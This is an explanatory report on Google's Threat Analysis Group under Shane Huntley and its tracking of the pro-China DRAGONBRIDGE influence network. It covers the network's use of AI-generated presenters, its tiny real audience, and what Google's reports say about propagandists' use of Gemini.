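# Shane Huntley and Google's Threat Analysis Group on AI-generated content in influence operations

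## Shane Huntley, Google's Threat Analysis Group and the DRAGONBRIDGE network

Shane Huntley is a security executive at Google and a cofounder of its Threat Analysis Group (TAG), the team that tracks government-backed hackers and covert propaganda on Google's products. Since 2019 TAG has followed a large pro-China propaganda network that Google calls DRAGONBRIDGE. Its operators post in enormous volume and were early to use AI-generated images and news presenters, yet Google has reported year after year that hardly any real people watch. That record helps in judging whether generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) makes propaganda more effective or only cheaper to produce.

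An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape public opinion while hiding who is speaking. Google also uses the term "information operation", and its guide to election protections in Canada describes such campaigns as deceptive, coordinated attempts "to covertly influence online messaging". The deception concerns the speaker, and the content may be true. An embassy that posts a video praising its government under its own name is doing ordinary public relations. If it posted the same video through three hundred channels posing as unconnected hobbyists, that would be an influence operation, even if every word were true. Google writes that state-aligned operations often aim to mislead a population, or to encourage social division and mistrust of leaders and institutions.

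Organic engagement comes from real people outside a network, while inauthentic engagement comes from accounts that the network's operators control. Suppose a channel posts a video about Taiwan that gets 100 views and a dozen comments. If 95 of those views and all of the comments came from the operators' other accounts, the video has had five organic views. A visitor to the page sees only the totals, but Google can examine the accounts behind them. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat Google's analysis when it reports that a network has "practically no organic engagement".

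### Huntley's career

Huntley joined Google in 2010. Before that he was a technical director in the Australian intelligence community, according to OffensiveCon's *Shane Huntley*, a 2022 conference biography. By the 2018 US midterm elections, the New York Times' *Mystery of the Midterm Elections* introduced him as director of Google's "most advanced team of threat detectors", and from 2019 to 2023 he appeared publicly as director or senior director of TAG. The year the team began is less clear. Huntley wrote in 2019 that Google had invested in countering government-backed hacking for more than a decade. He had worked there for less time than that, so the work presumably predates the team he helped to found.

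His title had changed by 2024, when Nikkei Asia's *Google's Approach to Security in the Age of AI* listed him as senior director of the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the larger organisation that absorbed TAG. The most recent listing, iThome's *Shane Huntley*, a speaker biography for a 2026 Taiwanese security conference, describes him as a senior director and GTIG's chief technology officer. Google's *Shane Huntley*, his author page on the company's blog, still gives his old TAG title, which is probably why people still describe him as the head of TAG.

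### What TAG does and what it can see

Most of TAG's work concerns hackers. Huntley (2019), in *Protecting users from government-backed hacking and disinformation*, counted more than 270 groups from over 50 countries, whose aims included stealing intellectual property, targeting dissidents and spreading coordinated disinformation. Over three months that year, Google warned more than 12,000 users in 149 countries that government-backed attackers had tried to phish them. Huntley called TAG "one part" of a broader effort at Google and YouTube against influence operations. TAG's analysts investigate networks and share information with other companies and law enforcement, while Trust and Safety teams also help remove the channels.

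The team can see activity across Google's own products: YouTube, the blog host Blogger, advertising accounts, the Play app store, and the websites that Google News and Discover (a feed of suggested articles) might otherwise show. This gives Google evidence that nobody outside the company has. In August 2019, for instance, its investigators could tell that the operators of a set of channels were using VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. Later they could see that DRAGONBRIDGE was posting from dormant accounts that someone else had once used to make money.

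TAG has no such access on X, Facebook, Reddit or Instagram. In one of Huntley's examples from 2019, a Russia-affiliated operation ran fake news outlets aimed at several African countries, with local people posting on its behalf so that the material looked home-grown. Google closed 15 YouTube channels and the associated accounts, but Huntley noted that activity on Google's services was limited and that the discovery matched one Facebook had announced. A campaign can be small on YouTube and large elsewhere, and TAG would see only the small part. It depends on tips for the rest. In the first quarter of 2026, Google credited leads from Meta, Facebook's owner, in four of its cases.

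Mandiant, a security firm known for investigating break-ins at other organisations, fills some of that gap because its analysts follow influence networks on platforms that Google does not run. It was part of Google Cloud by February 2023, when it and the Threat Analysis Group contributed to Google's *Fog of War* (2023), a joint report on the cyber side of the war in Ukraine. The arrangement has mattered particularly for DRAGONBRIDGE, because Mandiant supplied the observations from outside Google's products in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* (Butler, 2024). These include the main exception to the network's general failure, a small group of accounts that won some apparently real engagement, chiefly on X.

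Google then combined TAG with Mandiant's intelligence arm to form GTIG, which existed by 2024. *Introducing Google Threat Intelligence* (Potti and Joyce, 2024) announced a similarly named but separate product for customers, Google Threat Intelligence, in May 2024. TAG and Mandiant had each built their own system for tracking and naming adversaries, and GTIG began to roll out a single naming scheme only in July 2026.

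### The bulletins, and who wrote what

TAG's regular publication on influence operations was the *TAG Bulletin*, a quarterly list of the campaigns that Google had removed. In a typical entry, Huntley (2020) reported that Google terminated 1,846 YouTube channels and five blogs linked to China in August 2020. Most of the channels carried spam in Chinese about music, entertainment and lifestyle, and a small subset carried English-language material about Hong Kong and the American response to COVID-19. Later entries have kept roughly the same form, with the number of removals, usually a country, the language and the political slant. They include no view counts or information on whether anyone used AI to make the material. The entries help track a network's persistence but are nearly useless for judging its reach, so evidence on audiences has to come from Google's longer posts.

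In 2026, Google renamed its *TAG Bulletin* the *Influence Operations Bulletin*, keeping the layout and much of the wording. Neither the *TAG Bulletin* for the last quarter of 2025 (last updated January 2026) nor the *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) uses the name DRAGONBRIDGE. Both have a monthly entry for a "coordinated inauthentic network" linked to the People's Republic of China (PRC) that uploads material in Chinese and English about Chinese and American foreign affairs, and each entry refers to Google's previous reports. This network is almost certainly DRAGONBRIDGE. If so, it was still the largest item in both quarters, with 10,100 YouTube channels in the last three months of 2025 and 5,952 in the first three of 2026. The monthly figures vary widely (105 channels in November, 6,280 in December), which may reflect the timing of Google's sweeps as much as anything the operators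 did.

Huntley did not write everything TAG has published, but he signed its bulletins in their early years and was still doing so in December 2021 (Huntley, 2021, *TAG Bulletin*). He also wrote Google's *How we're tackling evolving online threats* (2020), as Goodfellow (2020) reported at the time for the trade publication Campaign Asia. That post describes the DRAGONBRIDGE network before Google's public posts had a name for it. Huntley called it a large spam network linked to China, and wrote that most of its videos had fewer than 10 views, mostly from related spam accounts. His post is the earliest version of the finding that the network had almost no audience.

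Zak Butler and colleagues at TAG wrote the later, better-known posts that use the name DRAGONBRIDGE, which contain the annual engagement figures and the accounts of AI-generated presenters. These findings can fairly be attributed to TAG, the team Huntley built, but they are not statements by Huntley. The same is true of GTIG's recent research on AI. Aurora Blum and three colleagues signed Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published that November.

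### DRAGONBRIDGE: origins and names

The DRAGONBRIDGE network came to light through the Hong Kong protests of 2019. That August, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube each removed accounts belonging to what Graphika's *Spamouflage* calls a Chinese state-linked information operation. Analysts at Graphika, a company that maps online networks, traced connections from those accounts and found this second network, which was "far less professional" and boosted attacks on critics of the Chinese government. Someone appeared to have assembled it hastily from accounts available for sale, many with no visible connection to China. Parts of it had been active since the second half of 2018, so the usual start date of 2019 is when researchers noticed the network and TAG began to track it.

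DRAGONBRIDGE is Google's name for the network that Graphika named Spamouflage Dragon, often shortened to Spamouflage. Google's posts list "Spamouflage Dragon" as an alias. Graphika chose the name because some of the network's accounts scattered political posts among large quantities of spam about scenery, poetry and sports. In *Spamouflage Dragon Goes to America*, Graphika suggests that the spam might be camouflage, or that the accounts might belong to commercial amplifiers hired for the occasion. The platforms' takedowns in August and September 2019 briefly drove the network into hiding. According to Graphika, its operators had turned to COVID-19 by February 2020 and were publishing videos in English by June.

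Google's July 2026 naming scheme does not seem to have changed this. Under the *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), Chinese groups receive a two-word name ending in CASTLE. For example, APT31, the hackers who targeted the email accounts of Joe Biden's campaign staff in 2020, became TIDE CASTLE. DRAGONBRIDGE is not in the table of selected new names that Google added on July 30. Google started with several dozen of the most active groups and said it would rename others over time, so DRAGONBRIDGE may still get a new name.

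### How firmly Google ties the network to China

Google was cautious at first about attributing the activity to China. In August 2019, Huntley announced in Google's *Maintaining the integrity of our platforms* that the company had disabled 210 YouTube channels that were uploading videos about the Hong Kong protests in a coordinated way. He wrote only that the discovery was "consistent with" what Facebook and Twitter had announced about China. Culliford and Dave (2019), reporting for Reuters, noted that he had not identified where the channels came from. By the autumn of 2020 he was describing a network as "linked to China", and Google has used that phrase or a close variant without hedging ever since.

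"Linked to" is a fairly loose phrase. Google names organisations in some of its bulletins, including the Internet Research Agency in Russia, the public relations firm Estraterra in a case linked to Ecuador, and the American firm CLS Strategies. In its reviews of DRAGONBRIDGE it names no ministry, company or individual, but it does publish evidence of the network's behaviour. In the summer of 2022, the network's accounts attacked Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, over her expected visit to Taipei. When the Chinese military began drills around Taiwan in early August, the accounts switched to military-themed videos and calls for Taiwan's president to "surrender", with uniform titles and hashtags across channels. This coordination suggests that someone was giving instructions. It fits a government office about as well as a contractor working to a government's brief,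 and Google's public posts do not establish which it was.

### Audiences, themes and spam

DRAGONBRIDGE mainly targets Chinese speakers, with a smaller share of material in English and other languages. Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* lists the pro-China themes as praise for China's handling of the pandemic, criticism of pro-democracy protests and, increasingly, support for unification with Taiwan. The videos also regularly portray the United States as divided, violent and hypocritical, using topics in the news such as racial inequality, inflation and the war in Ukraine. In May 2024 they covered the arrest of student protesters on American campuses, which Butler says the operators contrasted with Western media's sympathy for protesters in Hong Kong.

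DRAGONBRIDGE's operators did not openly back any candidate in American elections up to 2022. They criticised both presidential candidates in 2020, and before the 2022 midterms they used a video to present voting itself as a waste of time. They were blunter in Taiwan, where they used a song ahead of the January 2024 election to tell people not to vote for the governing Democratic Progressive Party. The song was part of what was then their largest campaign using generative AI.

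Political material is a small fraction of the network's output. The rest is mostly clips of animals, landscapes, food and sports, often with blurred pictures or garbled sound. One video still had its "Lorem Ipsum" placeholder text on screen. The operators buy Google accounts in bulk from people who create them for sale, and they run thousands at a time. Writing about the Taiwan drills, Google refers to the network's "usual misdirecting spam", which suggests that its analysts lean towards the camouflage explanation, though the use of second-hand accounts would also fit Graphika's idea of rented amplifiers. The spam makes the network's reach harder to measure, because an average over all of DRAGONBRIDGE's videos mostly reflects the nonpolitical clips and is a limited guide to how the political ones fared.

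## How DRAGONBRIDGE used AI-generated content and how few people watched it

DRAGONBRIDGE's operators already made videos cheaply before they had AI presenters. A typical political video combines stock clips, news footage and publicly available pictures with overlaid text and a robotic voice reading the script. Butler noticed awkward phrasing in the voiceovers and captions of videos about Taiwan, which suggests that the operators used machine translation. Some videos imitate television news more closely, with opening graphics, dramatic music and an anchor.

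The quality of the content depends partly on how much warning the operators have. After unexpected news, they usually post something within a few weeks, and it looks hurried. For an event with a known date, such as an election, they make the videos beforehand and release them in a burst. They can also do better work when they choose to. In 2022 Google found a small number of channels with human narrators, a talk show with a real person on camera, animated political cartoons, and propaganda mixed in with beauty advice and cooking tips. This work takes people and time, whereas an AI presenter gives a video roughly the look of a talk show without anyone having to appear on camera.

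### The first AI presenters and images

In late 2022, analysts at Graphika found two videos from a fictitious outlet called Wolf News, each with a lifelike anchor. One accused the American government of hypocrisy over gun violence, and the other stressed the importance of cooperation between China and the United States for the world economy. The analysts first thought the anchors were paid actors, but a reverse image search found the same faces in unrelated marketing videos, including one for a freight broker in which the male anchor introduces himself as an avatar. According to Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, both faces were in the catalogue of Synthesia, a British company whose software produces video of a digital person reading a customer's script, and whose rules barred political content.

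Graphika had not seen a state-aligned operation use footage of AI-generated people before. Apart from the anchors, the videos were typical, with stock images, a robotic English voiceover and scripts full of grammatical mistakes. None got more than 300 views. Graphika thought the main benefit to the operators was efficiency, since Synthesia could produce a video in minutes and subscriptions started at $30 a month.

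In March 2023, the network also used several AI-generated images to attack American leaders. The journalist Eliot Higgins had made at least one of them with the image generator Midjourney, apparently to demonstrate the tool, and a suspected DRAGONBRIDGE account reposted it. Mandiant's *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited* (Cantos, Riddell and Revelli, 2023) also describes an AI news presenter that Mandiant had reported to its customers in May 2023. The operators had probably made the presenter with D-ID, a rival of Synthesia, which would make it at least the second commercial service they had used. Mandiant saw no significant engagement with either the images or the presenter.

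The same analysts had not yet seen any influence operation use a large language model, the kind of AI that writes text. The closest example they gave was from February 2023, when DRAGONBRIDGE accounts accused ChatGPT of applying double standards to China and the United States.

Microsoft's researchers call the network Storm-1376. In August 2023 it spread claims that the US government had started the wildfires in Hawaii to test a weapon. Infosecurity Magazine's *China Using AI-Generated Content to Sow Division in US, Microsoft Finds* cites the episode as an example of Chinese operators using AI-generated content to inflame arguments among Americans.

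### The "secret history" of Tsai Ing-wen

The largest of the AI campaigns came just before Taiwan's election of 13 January 2024. It targeted President Tsai Ing-wen, who was not standing again, so the operators presumably hoped to damage her Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). The most detailed account is *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank.

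On 2 January, accounts linked to the network began flooding X, Facebook, Reddit, WeChat and TikTok with posts about a 318-page document, "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", which falsely accused Tsai of corruption and promiscuity. Someone had uploaded it to Zenodo, a repository for research data where operators linked to the network had earlier placed a document blaming the United States for Covid-19. The uploader had removed most of the file's metadata, but what remained showed that its author had used WPS, a word processor few people outside mainland China use. The operators also sent the link to prominent Chinese-language commentators, presumably hoping that one of them would publicise it.

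Videos followed, and ASPI counted at least 490 of them on YouTube between 4 and 10 January. AI-generated hosts spoke to the camera as if reading the news. Some looked realistic at first glance, while others were obviously computer animated. At least one was a D-ID avatar available only to paying subscribers, and another seems to have come from Weta365, an app by the Chinese company Mobvoi. Such videos had become easy to make. According to Li (2024), in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, staff at the Taiwan FactCheck Center tried the software then available and could produce a decent AI film in under thirty minutes.

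Taiwan AI Labs' *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* (2024) found that most of the channels were created between 5 and 8 January and had uploaded only "secret history" material. DRAGONBRIDGE had usually revived dormant accounts instead and surrounded its political content with spam. Austin Wang exposed the channels on the morning of 9 January and YouTube suspended them soon afterwards, so most can have lasted only a few days.

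Butler reported that the campaign posted thousands of videos and comments on YouTube and got practically no engagement from real users. His figure includes comments, so it does not conflict with ASPI's. The Taiwanese press covered the campaign and noted the low views. An unnamed national security official told the Taipei Times that the makers had used AI for the hosts and voiceovers, according to *China may be behind fake videos of Taiwan’s leader, report says* (2024), a Bloomberg story carried by Daily Maverick.

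In addition to the "secret history", Microsoft attributed to the network a fake audio clip, probably AI-generated, in which a former presidential candidate seemed to endorse a rival in that election, and AI-made memes accusing the DPP's Lai Ching-te of corruption. AI News reported that Microsoft considered this the first documented attempt by a state actor to sway a foreign vote with AI-made content. Lai won the presidency, though his party lost its majority in the legislature. ASPI judged that China's operations probably had minimal impact on the election, though it conceded that their effect was hard to assess. It thought discontent over domestic policy and living costs was a likelier reason for the lost majority.

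### How the operators looked for viewers

A new channel has no subscribers to notify when it uploads a video. DRAGONBRIDGE tried to make up for this mainly by posting large numbers of videos. In 2023 Google removed about 16 videos per channel across tens of thousands of channels. The operators also tried to reach other people's audiences by commenting under legitimate users' videos. During the Tsai campaign, those comments linked to the network's own videos and to the document.

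They posted the same material on other platforms, including Instagram, Medium and small online forums. Google could not measure how many people it reached through Facebook. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau found that several Facebook pages, some run from Cambodia and Myanmar, had boosted AI-generated videos during the election. Li reports that these videos ended up in local Taiwanese groups about entertainment, religion and community affairs, whose members might never have looked for political videos.

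### Views and subscribers

Google has published detailed audience figures for two years of removals.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube channels disabled | 53,177 | over 57,000 |
| Channels with no subscribers | 58% | 80% |
| Videos with no views | 42% | 30% |
| Videos with fewer than 100 views | 83% | over 65% |

In 2023, about 45,600 of DRAGONBRIDGE's 57,000 channels (80%) had no subscribers, and about 11,400 had at least one. Google suspended over 900,000 videos that year. Around 270,000 had never been viewed, about 315,000 had between one and 99 views, and up to about 315,000 had 100 or more. These figures are approximate because Google rounded its totals. Of the network's blogs that Google removed in December 2022, nearly 95% had ten views or fewer and over 96% had no comments.

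Between the two years, the share of videos with at least 100 views roughly doubled, from 17% to about 35%. This does not necessarily mean that more outsiders were watching, because the network runs thousands of accounts at a time and a hundred of them could produce those views on their own. Google found in both years that almost all engagement came from the network's own accounts. The share of channels with no subscribers also rose, which would be unexpected if more people were becoming interested. The operators may have clicked on their own videos more, or the videos may have stayed up longer before removal. Google did not publish organic views separately, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these mattered or rule out a small increase in real viewers.

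The percentages also don't show how many people watched the most popular videos. If ten of the 315,000 had each drawn a million real viewers, every figure in the table would be the same. Only Google's general statement that the network had "practically no organic engagement" rules this out.

### The accounts on X that did better

According to Butler, Mandiant found that a small set of accounts posting about American politics drew more engagement from seemingly authentic users than the network usually gets, mostly on X. Their operators posed as US residents, copied posts from real users and posted AI-generated images. They also joined "follow trains", in which people agree to follow one another's accounts, and so picked up followers who did not know who they were following.

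Microsoft's *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities* (2023) described similar methods at about the same time, reporting that Chinese operators were using image generators to imitate American voters from across the political spectrum. Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024) reported that by the following spring, Chinese operators were using fake accounts to ask voters what divided them most. Some of these may be the accounts Mandiant was watching, but the descriptions are too general to be sure.

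It is hard to know how much AI helped. The operators changed several things at once, and an account that has borrowed a believable identity, real people's posts and a set of followers would probably do better than a DRAGONBRIDGE channel even with ordinary photographs. Butler gave no numbers for the engagement, and Mandiant was judging from outside the platform, which is why it wrote "seemingly" authentic. Still, the accounts show that the operators could reach some real people when they put effort into seeming like members of a community.

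### How much the low numbers prove

Every view count in Google's figures stopped when Google removed the video, and Google has not published how long DRAGONBRIDGE's videos typically stayed up. This hardly affects estimates of how many people saw the propaganda, since a deleted video gains no more viewers, but it makes it much harder to tell whether people would have watched AI-generated propaganda if Google had left it up.

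Google's best evidence that quick removal wasn't the only thing keeping the numbers down is that the early views and comments came almost entirely from the network itself. If removal were the only cause, one would expect a fair share of them to come from strangers. This isn't conclusive, because the operators' accounts may get to a new video first. But the network also did badly where Google couldn't remove anything. The Wolf News videos appeared on Facebook and Twitter as well as YouTube, and Mandiant found limited or no authentic engagement with most of the network's activity on other platforms. X, formerly Twitter, was slow to act against such accounts. ASPI found that it had suspended only one of seven accounts that Meta had publicly tied to a different China-based network.

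There is much less evidence for Google's claim about AI. Butler wrote that AI-generated videos and images had "not resulted in significantly higher engagement from real viewers", but Google has not published how many videos used AI or how their views compared with those of other videos. A fair test would compare AI and non-AI videos on the same subject, posted by similar channels and left up for the same length of time. Even then, DRAGONBRIDGE would be a poor test case, because people have to come across a video before a convincing presenter can make any difference to them, and a channel that nobody follows may get no views however good its videos are.

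In late 2023 ASPI found a separate network of YouTube channels, also originating in China, that used AI-generated voiceovers to promote claims such as China winning its technology war with the United States. The network had just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Some of that audience may have been inauthentic, but its size makes it hard to blame DRAGONBRIDGE's failure on viewers' dislike of AI narration. DRAGONBRIDGE's weak scripts and lack of followers seem more likely causes.

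Google itself decides which channels belong to the network, removes them and publishes the statistics. Its figures cover only what it caught, and clumsy accounts posting in unison are presumably easier to catch than careful ones. If a few DRAGONBRIDGE channels did win a real following by passing as ordinary users, those are the most likely to be missing from the figures. This doesn't suggest that Google's numbers are false, though ASPI complained that independent researchers lack access to archives of what the platforms take down.

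Views are a rough guide to influence because a person can watch a video and believe none of it. A campaign can also do harm with hardly any audience if it aims to intimidate someone. Before Taiwan's election, accounts linked to the network posted masses of sexual insults in reply to Lin Ching-yi, a DPP legislator, which could intimidate her even if nobody else read them.

### Removals since 2024

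Google's audience figures are also getting old. Butler reported that Google had disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in the first quarter of 2024, bringing the total since tracking began to over 175,000. Only the quarterly bulletins cover later activity. The table adds up their monthly entries for an unnamed China-linked network that is almost certainly DRAGONBRIDGE.

| Bulletin | YouTube channels removed |
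|---|---|
| Google, Q1 2025 | 15,876 |
| Google, Q2 2025 | 7,735 |
| Google, Q3 2025 | 11,514 |
| Google, Q4 2025 | 10,100 |
| Google, Q1 2026 | 5,952 |
| Google, Q2 2026 | 9,173 |

The last row comes from Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026), published that July. Google removed 45,225 channels in 2025, fewer than in 2022 or 2023. It removed 15,125 in the first half of 2026, about a third fewer than in the same months of 2025. The operators may have been posting less, or Google may have been catching less of what they posted. Like the earlier bulletins, these six have no figures on audiences or AI use.

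## What Huntley and Google concluded about generative AI and propaganda

Huntley does not seem to have published a view on AI-generated propaganda. His known statements about influence operations mostly predate generative AI, and his later remarks on AI are about hacking and defending against it. The conclusion that AI has made propagandists more productive without giving them new capabilities comes from reports that Google credits to its threat intelligence group (GTIG) or to other named staff. Huntley is a senior director there and may well agree, but it is safer to attribute the conclusion to Google.

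### Huntley's statements on influence operations and AI

When Huntley wrote about the network's tiny audience in 2020, its operators were not yet known to use AI presenters. That August, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he also discussed Google's work against influence campaigns in *Shane Huntley on Countering Digital Threats at Google*, a podcast episode from the American national security publication Lawfare (Patja, Polyakova and colleagues, 2020).

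By 2024 Huntley was speaking about AI as a tool for security teams. In a talk reported by Nikkei Asia, he argued that AI might end attackers' long-standing advantage of needing to find only one weakness while defenders have to protect everything. He said he tended to be optimistic, partly because companies like Google hold vast amounts of security data that AI can learn from, and partly because automation could give decent protection to organisations with no security staff. This argument doesn't apply easily to propaganda, because a propagandist only needs to publish something and have people see it, so there is no break-in for defenders to block.

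Google has described propagandists' use of AI in terms of speed and volume. The closest Huntley has come to this conclusion is a remark about cybercrime. According to Inshorts' *AI is industrialising cybercrime*, Huntley, by then chief technology officer, said that AI lets both attackers and defenders "operate faster and at greater scale", and that ransomware and cybercrime had already become industrialised and AI was accelerating the trend.

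Others at Google did speak publicly about propaganda. Charley Snyder, then its head of security policy, told a security summit in October 2023 that attackers were "absolutely experimenting" with AI to generate "inauthentic content, propaganda and the like", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Google published its first detailed account of how attackers were using AI fifteen months later.

### Cost, quality, reach and persuasion

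AI could make propaganda cheaper to produce, better made, more widely seen or more persuasive. Any of the first three could happen without changing people's minds. DiResta (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writing that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still an open question whether they influence public opinion.

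Google has good evidence that operators use AI to save work. It can read their requests to Gemini, its AI assistant, and much of what they ask for is work that a translator or copy editor would otherwise have done. But Google has not published any estimate of the hours or money saved.

There is less evidence that generative AI has improved the quality of propaganda. Google knows that some operators asked Gemini to make their English sound like a native speaker's. Using the result would remove one of the more obvious signs of a foreign campaign and presumably improve the text. But Google has not compared propaganda from before and after its makers began using Gemini, and DRAGONBRIDGE's videos were still clumsy after it began using AI presenters.

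Google's evidence on reach consists of audience figures for one network, DRAGONBRIDGE, mainly on YouTube. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) extended Google's earlier finding by a few months, reporting that the network kept using AI-generated video through 2024 without significantly higher engagement from real viewers.

Google has published no direct evidence on how persuasive AI-generated content is. In 2023, its Mandiant analysts warned that hyper-realistic AI content might persuade people more than earlier fabrications had. They gave the example of CyberBerkut, a Russian "hacktivist" group that had claimed to leak recordings of incriminating phone calls. Such a group could use a model trained on a real person's voice to fabricate a call. DRAGONBRIDGE's failure doesn't contradict this prediction, since hardly anyone saw its videos.

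The evidence for Google's conclusion that AI has not made influence operations much more effective is mostly DRAGONBRIDGE's lack of viewers and the absence of any striking new method in the prompts. This is reasonable evidence that nothing dramatic had happened in the operations Google was watching, but much weaker evidence about small improvements, which neither source would reliably reveal.

### What counts as a breakthrough

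Google contrasts productivity gains with "novel" or "breakthrough" capabilities but has not defined the boundary precisely. In February 2026 it referred to breakthroughs "that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". An operator who translates forty articles a day instead of four is more productive. Most analysts would call it a breakthrough if the same operator could run a thousand fake people, each holding a convincing conversation with a different voter, because no propaganda office has had enough staff to do that.

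The example also shows that a productivity gain can amount to a new capability. The thousand conversations consist of ordinary writing, but they take so little effort to produce that a new kind of campaign becomes possible. A long series of reports could therefore find "only" productivity gains while influence operations gradually move toward something that matters more.

### What operators asked Gemini for

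Google published its first study of Gemini misuse on 29 January 2025. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024. Google started with hacking groups and influence operators it was already tracking and used technical signals to connect them to activity on Gemini's web application. It then examined their prompts using both human analysts and language models. The data would therefore omit any operator Google had not identified.

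| Operators linked to | Groups seen | Examples of research | Examples of writing and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 8 | Current events; other countries' Middle East policies | Catchy video titles and hashtags in English and Farsi; a report critical of Bahrain |
| China | 3 | Taiwanese politicians; foreign press coverage of China | Articles on social movements; a profile for a media company |
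| Russia | 4 | The war in Ukraine; tools for building chatbots | Headlines that attract more attention; a content strategy for several platforms |

Iran-linked operators sent three quarters of the prompts Gemini received from influence operators. They often asked it to translate existing articles and then explain what particular phrases meant in context. They also had it rewrite text about immigration and crime in a chosen style. To reach more people, some asked for text that search engines would rank highly or for ways to increase engagement on social media. Google did not report whether any of this advice worked.

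Iran's large share covers only the prompts that known operators sent to Google's assistant, Gemini, and a heavy Gemini user may produce less AI propaganda than someone who relies on another tool. Iranian operators also used other tools. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, notes in *America's Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence* (2025) that OpenAI had caught Iranian operators in August 2024 using its products to write about that year's US presidential election.

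DRAGONBRIDGE, the most prolific propaganda network that Google tracks, sent about three quarters of the prompts from China-linked operators. Iran accounted for three quarters of all influence-operation prompts, so DRAGONBRIDGE's share of the total was below a fifth. It mostly used Gemini for general research, including on the features of social media platforms and on politics in the United States and Taiwan, and asked it to write articles or other content in only a handful of cases. Its AI presenters, which are much better known than its use of Gemini, were made with other companies' software.

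Half of the Russian activity came from a group Google calls KRYMSKYBRIDGE and links to a consulting firm working with the Russian government. About 40% came from organisations that the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin used to control. Russian operators asked how to build an online chatbot and about developer tools for language models, and Google thought they might want to build AI systems on their own infrastructure.

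Much of this record concerns planning and research, as FDD pointed out at the time. Public discussion had focused on fake text and images, but the operators were also using AI to learn about their targets and decide where to post. Using AI to choose a better platform could help a campaign without leaving any trace of AI in what it publishes.

Google concluded that AI was useful to hackers and propagandists but "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". It said generative AI allowed both to "move faster and at higher volume", but that the language models of the day were unlikely to give them breakthrough capabilities on their own. Google also warned that new models and agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) were appearing constantly, and expected attackers to adopt them. FDD agreed that AI had not transformed foreign influence operations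 before the 2024 election. It cited a September 2024 US intelligence assessment that AI had improved and accelerated parts of such operations without revolutionising them.

### How the conclusion held up in later reports

In November 2025 Google announced that adversaries were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains". Sandra Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, made the same point in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*. Both statements referred to a change in malware, not propaganda. Attackers had begun to deploy programs that use AI to alter their own behaviour while running.

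Google's view of influence operations had not changed in its next report, of 12 February 2026, which described the operators' activity as similar to what it had found in January 2025. They were still using Gemini for research, writing and localisation (adapting material to a local audience), and had also asked for help with coding. Google saw no evidence of successful automation, and none of the attempts had produced a breakthrough.

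Google added that "we have not identified this generated content in the wild", meaning that it had not found the articles and other material in circulation. The operators may never have published them, or Google may have failed to recognise them. In the same passage, Google wrote that actors from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and propaganda for digital platforms and for physical media such as printed posters. Google most likely knew about the posters from the prompts but had not seen any on display, which would reconcile the two statements.

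Google was able to follow one hacking operation from the prompt to the attack. It reported that a group it calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and that it soon afterwards saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts. For influence operations, Google had the prompts but no audience figures for the material Gemini wrote, so it could not say how that material had performed.

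On 11 May 2026 Google repeated its February conclusion almost word for word, but noted two advances. Operators appeared to be getting better at building software tools to support their work, and more of them were using AI-generated narration on divisive political subjects. Better tools could matter more in the long run, because DRAGONBRIDGE already runs thousands of accounts, and software that gave each account its own wording and posting habits would make them harder to spot as a group. Google did not describe the tools in enough detail to tell whether any did this.

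The summary at the top of the May report is much more alarming than the section it summarises. In the summary, Google wrote that AI tools help influence operators with "the fabrication of digital consensus" by generating synthetic media and deepfakes "at scale". A fabricated consensus would presumably involve many fake people who seem to agree. Google's example is Operation Overload, a pro-Russia campaign whose makers apparently cloned the voices of real journalists to put false messages into news videos. This is impersonation, and Google called it a likely AI-supported advance on the campaign's established tactics. The section gives no count of the videos or their viewers. Its narrower conclusion is more reliable than the summary.

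Google published its next report on 8 September 2026, with a title about the move "from prompting to autonomy". Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* for the trade publication SecurityBrief, wrote that AI had made influence operations more productive in translation, content creation and building fake personas, but had not yet brought a major leap. Iranian operators, for example, were using one AI system to write prompts for image generators to create faces for their fake personas.

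According to Mitchell, Google had also not observed anyone successfully using interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. Such bots can hold conversations, which would let operators run far more accounts posing as Americans, like the ones that did relatively well on X. The finding is somewhat reassuring, though it doesn't rule out failed attempts or successful ones that nobody noticed.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, as saying of the September research that we can assume "all threat actors" are using AI and that their operations have benefited. Operations can benefit without making a major leap, since an operation can get cheaper translation and still have no audience.

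Google published its latest report on 16 November 2026 and declared in the title that "agentic" activity had crossed "a significant threshold". The accompanying post, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), is about a shift to autonomous attacks and how Google's products can defend against them. As in November 2025, the headline is about cyberattacks and is not a finding that propaganda had crossed the same threshold.

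### What Google can and cannot see

Google can read prompts to Gemini, but not prompts to other companies' assistants. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted misuse of its Claude models, including for influence operations, between December 2025 and August 2026. Because each company sees only the part of a campaign that passes through its own service, an operator who does research on Gemini, writes with Claude and makes videos with D-ID would look like a fairly modest user to each of them.

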